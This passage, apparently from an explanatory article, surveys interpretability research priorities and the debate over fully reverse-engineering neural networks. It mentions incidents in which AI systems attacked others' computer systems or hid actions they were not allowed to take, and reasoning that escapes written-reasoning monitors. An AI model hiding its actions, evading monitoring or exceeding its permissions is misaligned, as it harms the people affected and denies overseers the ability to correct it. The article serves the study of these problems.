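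Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. It had focused on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). By December 2026, it was giving more attention to work likely to affect safety immediately or within six to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

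Reading a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, developers have a greater need for tools that read them.

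Anthropic also wants useful results sooner because of several real incidents in which AI systems attacked other people's computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to find out soon after such an incident what led the model to act as it did. These reasons don't imply that a full decomposition is impossible.

### The case for full reverse engineering

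Some researchers think the laboratories are turning away from reverse engineering just as it is becoming more realistic. Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are understandable units. In passages that thezvi quotes, he says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, the weak results for sparse autoencoders are not a strong argument against reverse engineering, because they concern a substitute for neurons that may never have been necessary. Neuron descriptions would still have to outperform simpler methods on the same practical tasks.

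Dean Ball's essay *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in Hyperdimensional, compares neural networks to steam engines, which people used long before thermodynamics explained them. Ball suggests that with a comparable science of neural networks, developers could turn off the parts responsible for cheating or deception, identify the exact cause of a strange behaviour, and monitor models for deception while people use them.

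A tool built for a particular problem can't rule out unforeseen dangers, because that would require an account of the parts of the model nobody thought to examine. A probe for deception detects only the kind of deception that its examples cover, and an NLA may miss information that the model can't express in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that NLAs can't currently show what algorithms a model runs or how its representations combine across layers.

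People disagree about whether such an account is achievable. Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah's warning that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Ball is hopeful, but he cautions that Cammarata could be wrong about neurons, or right about them and wrong about what follows. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the essay makes some useful tasks look easier but doesn't show that researchers will soon solve interpretability.
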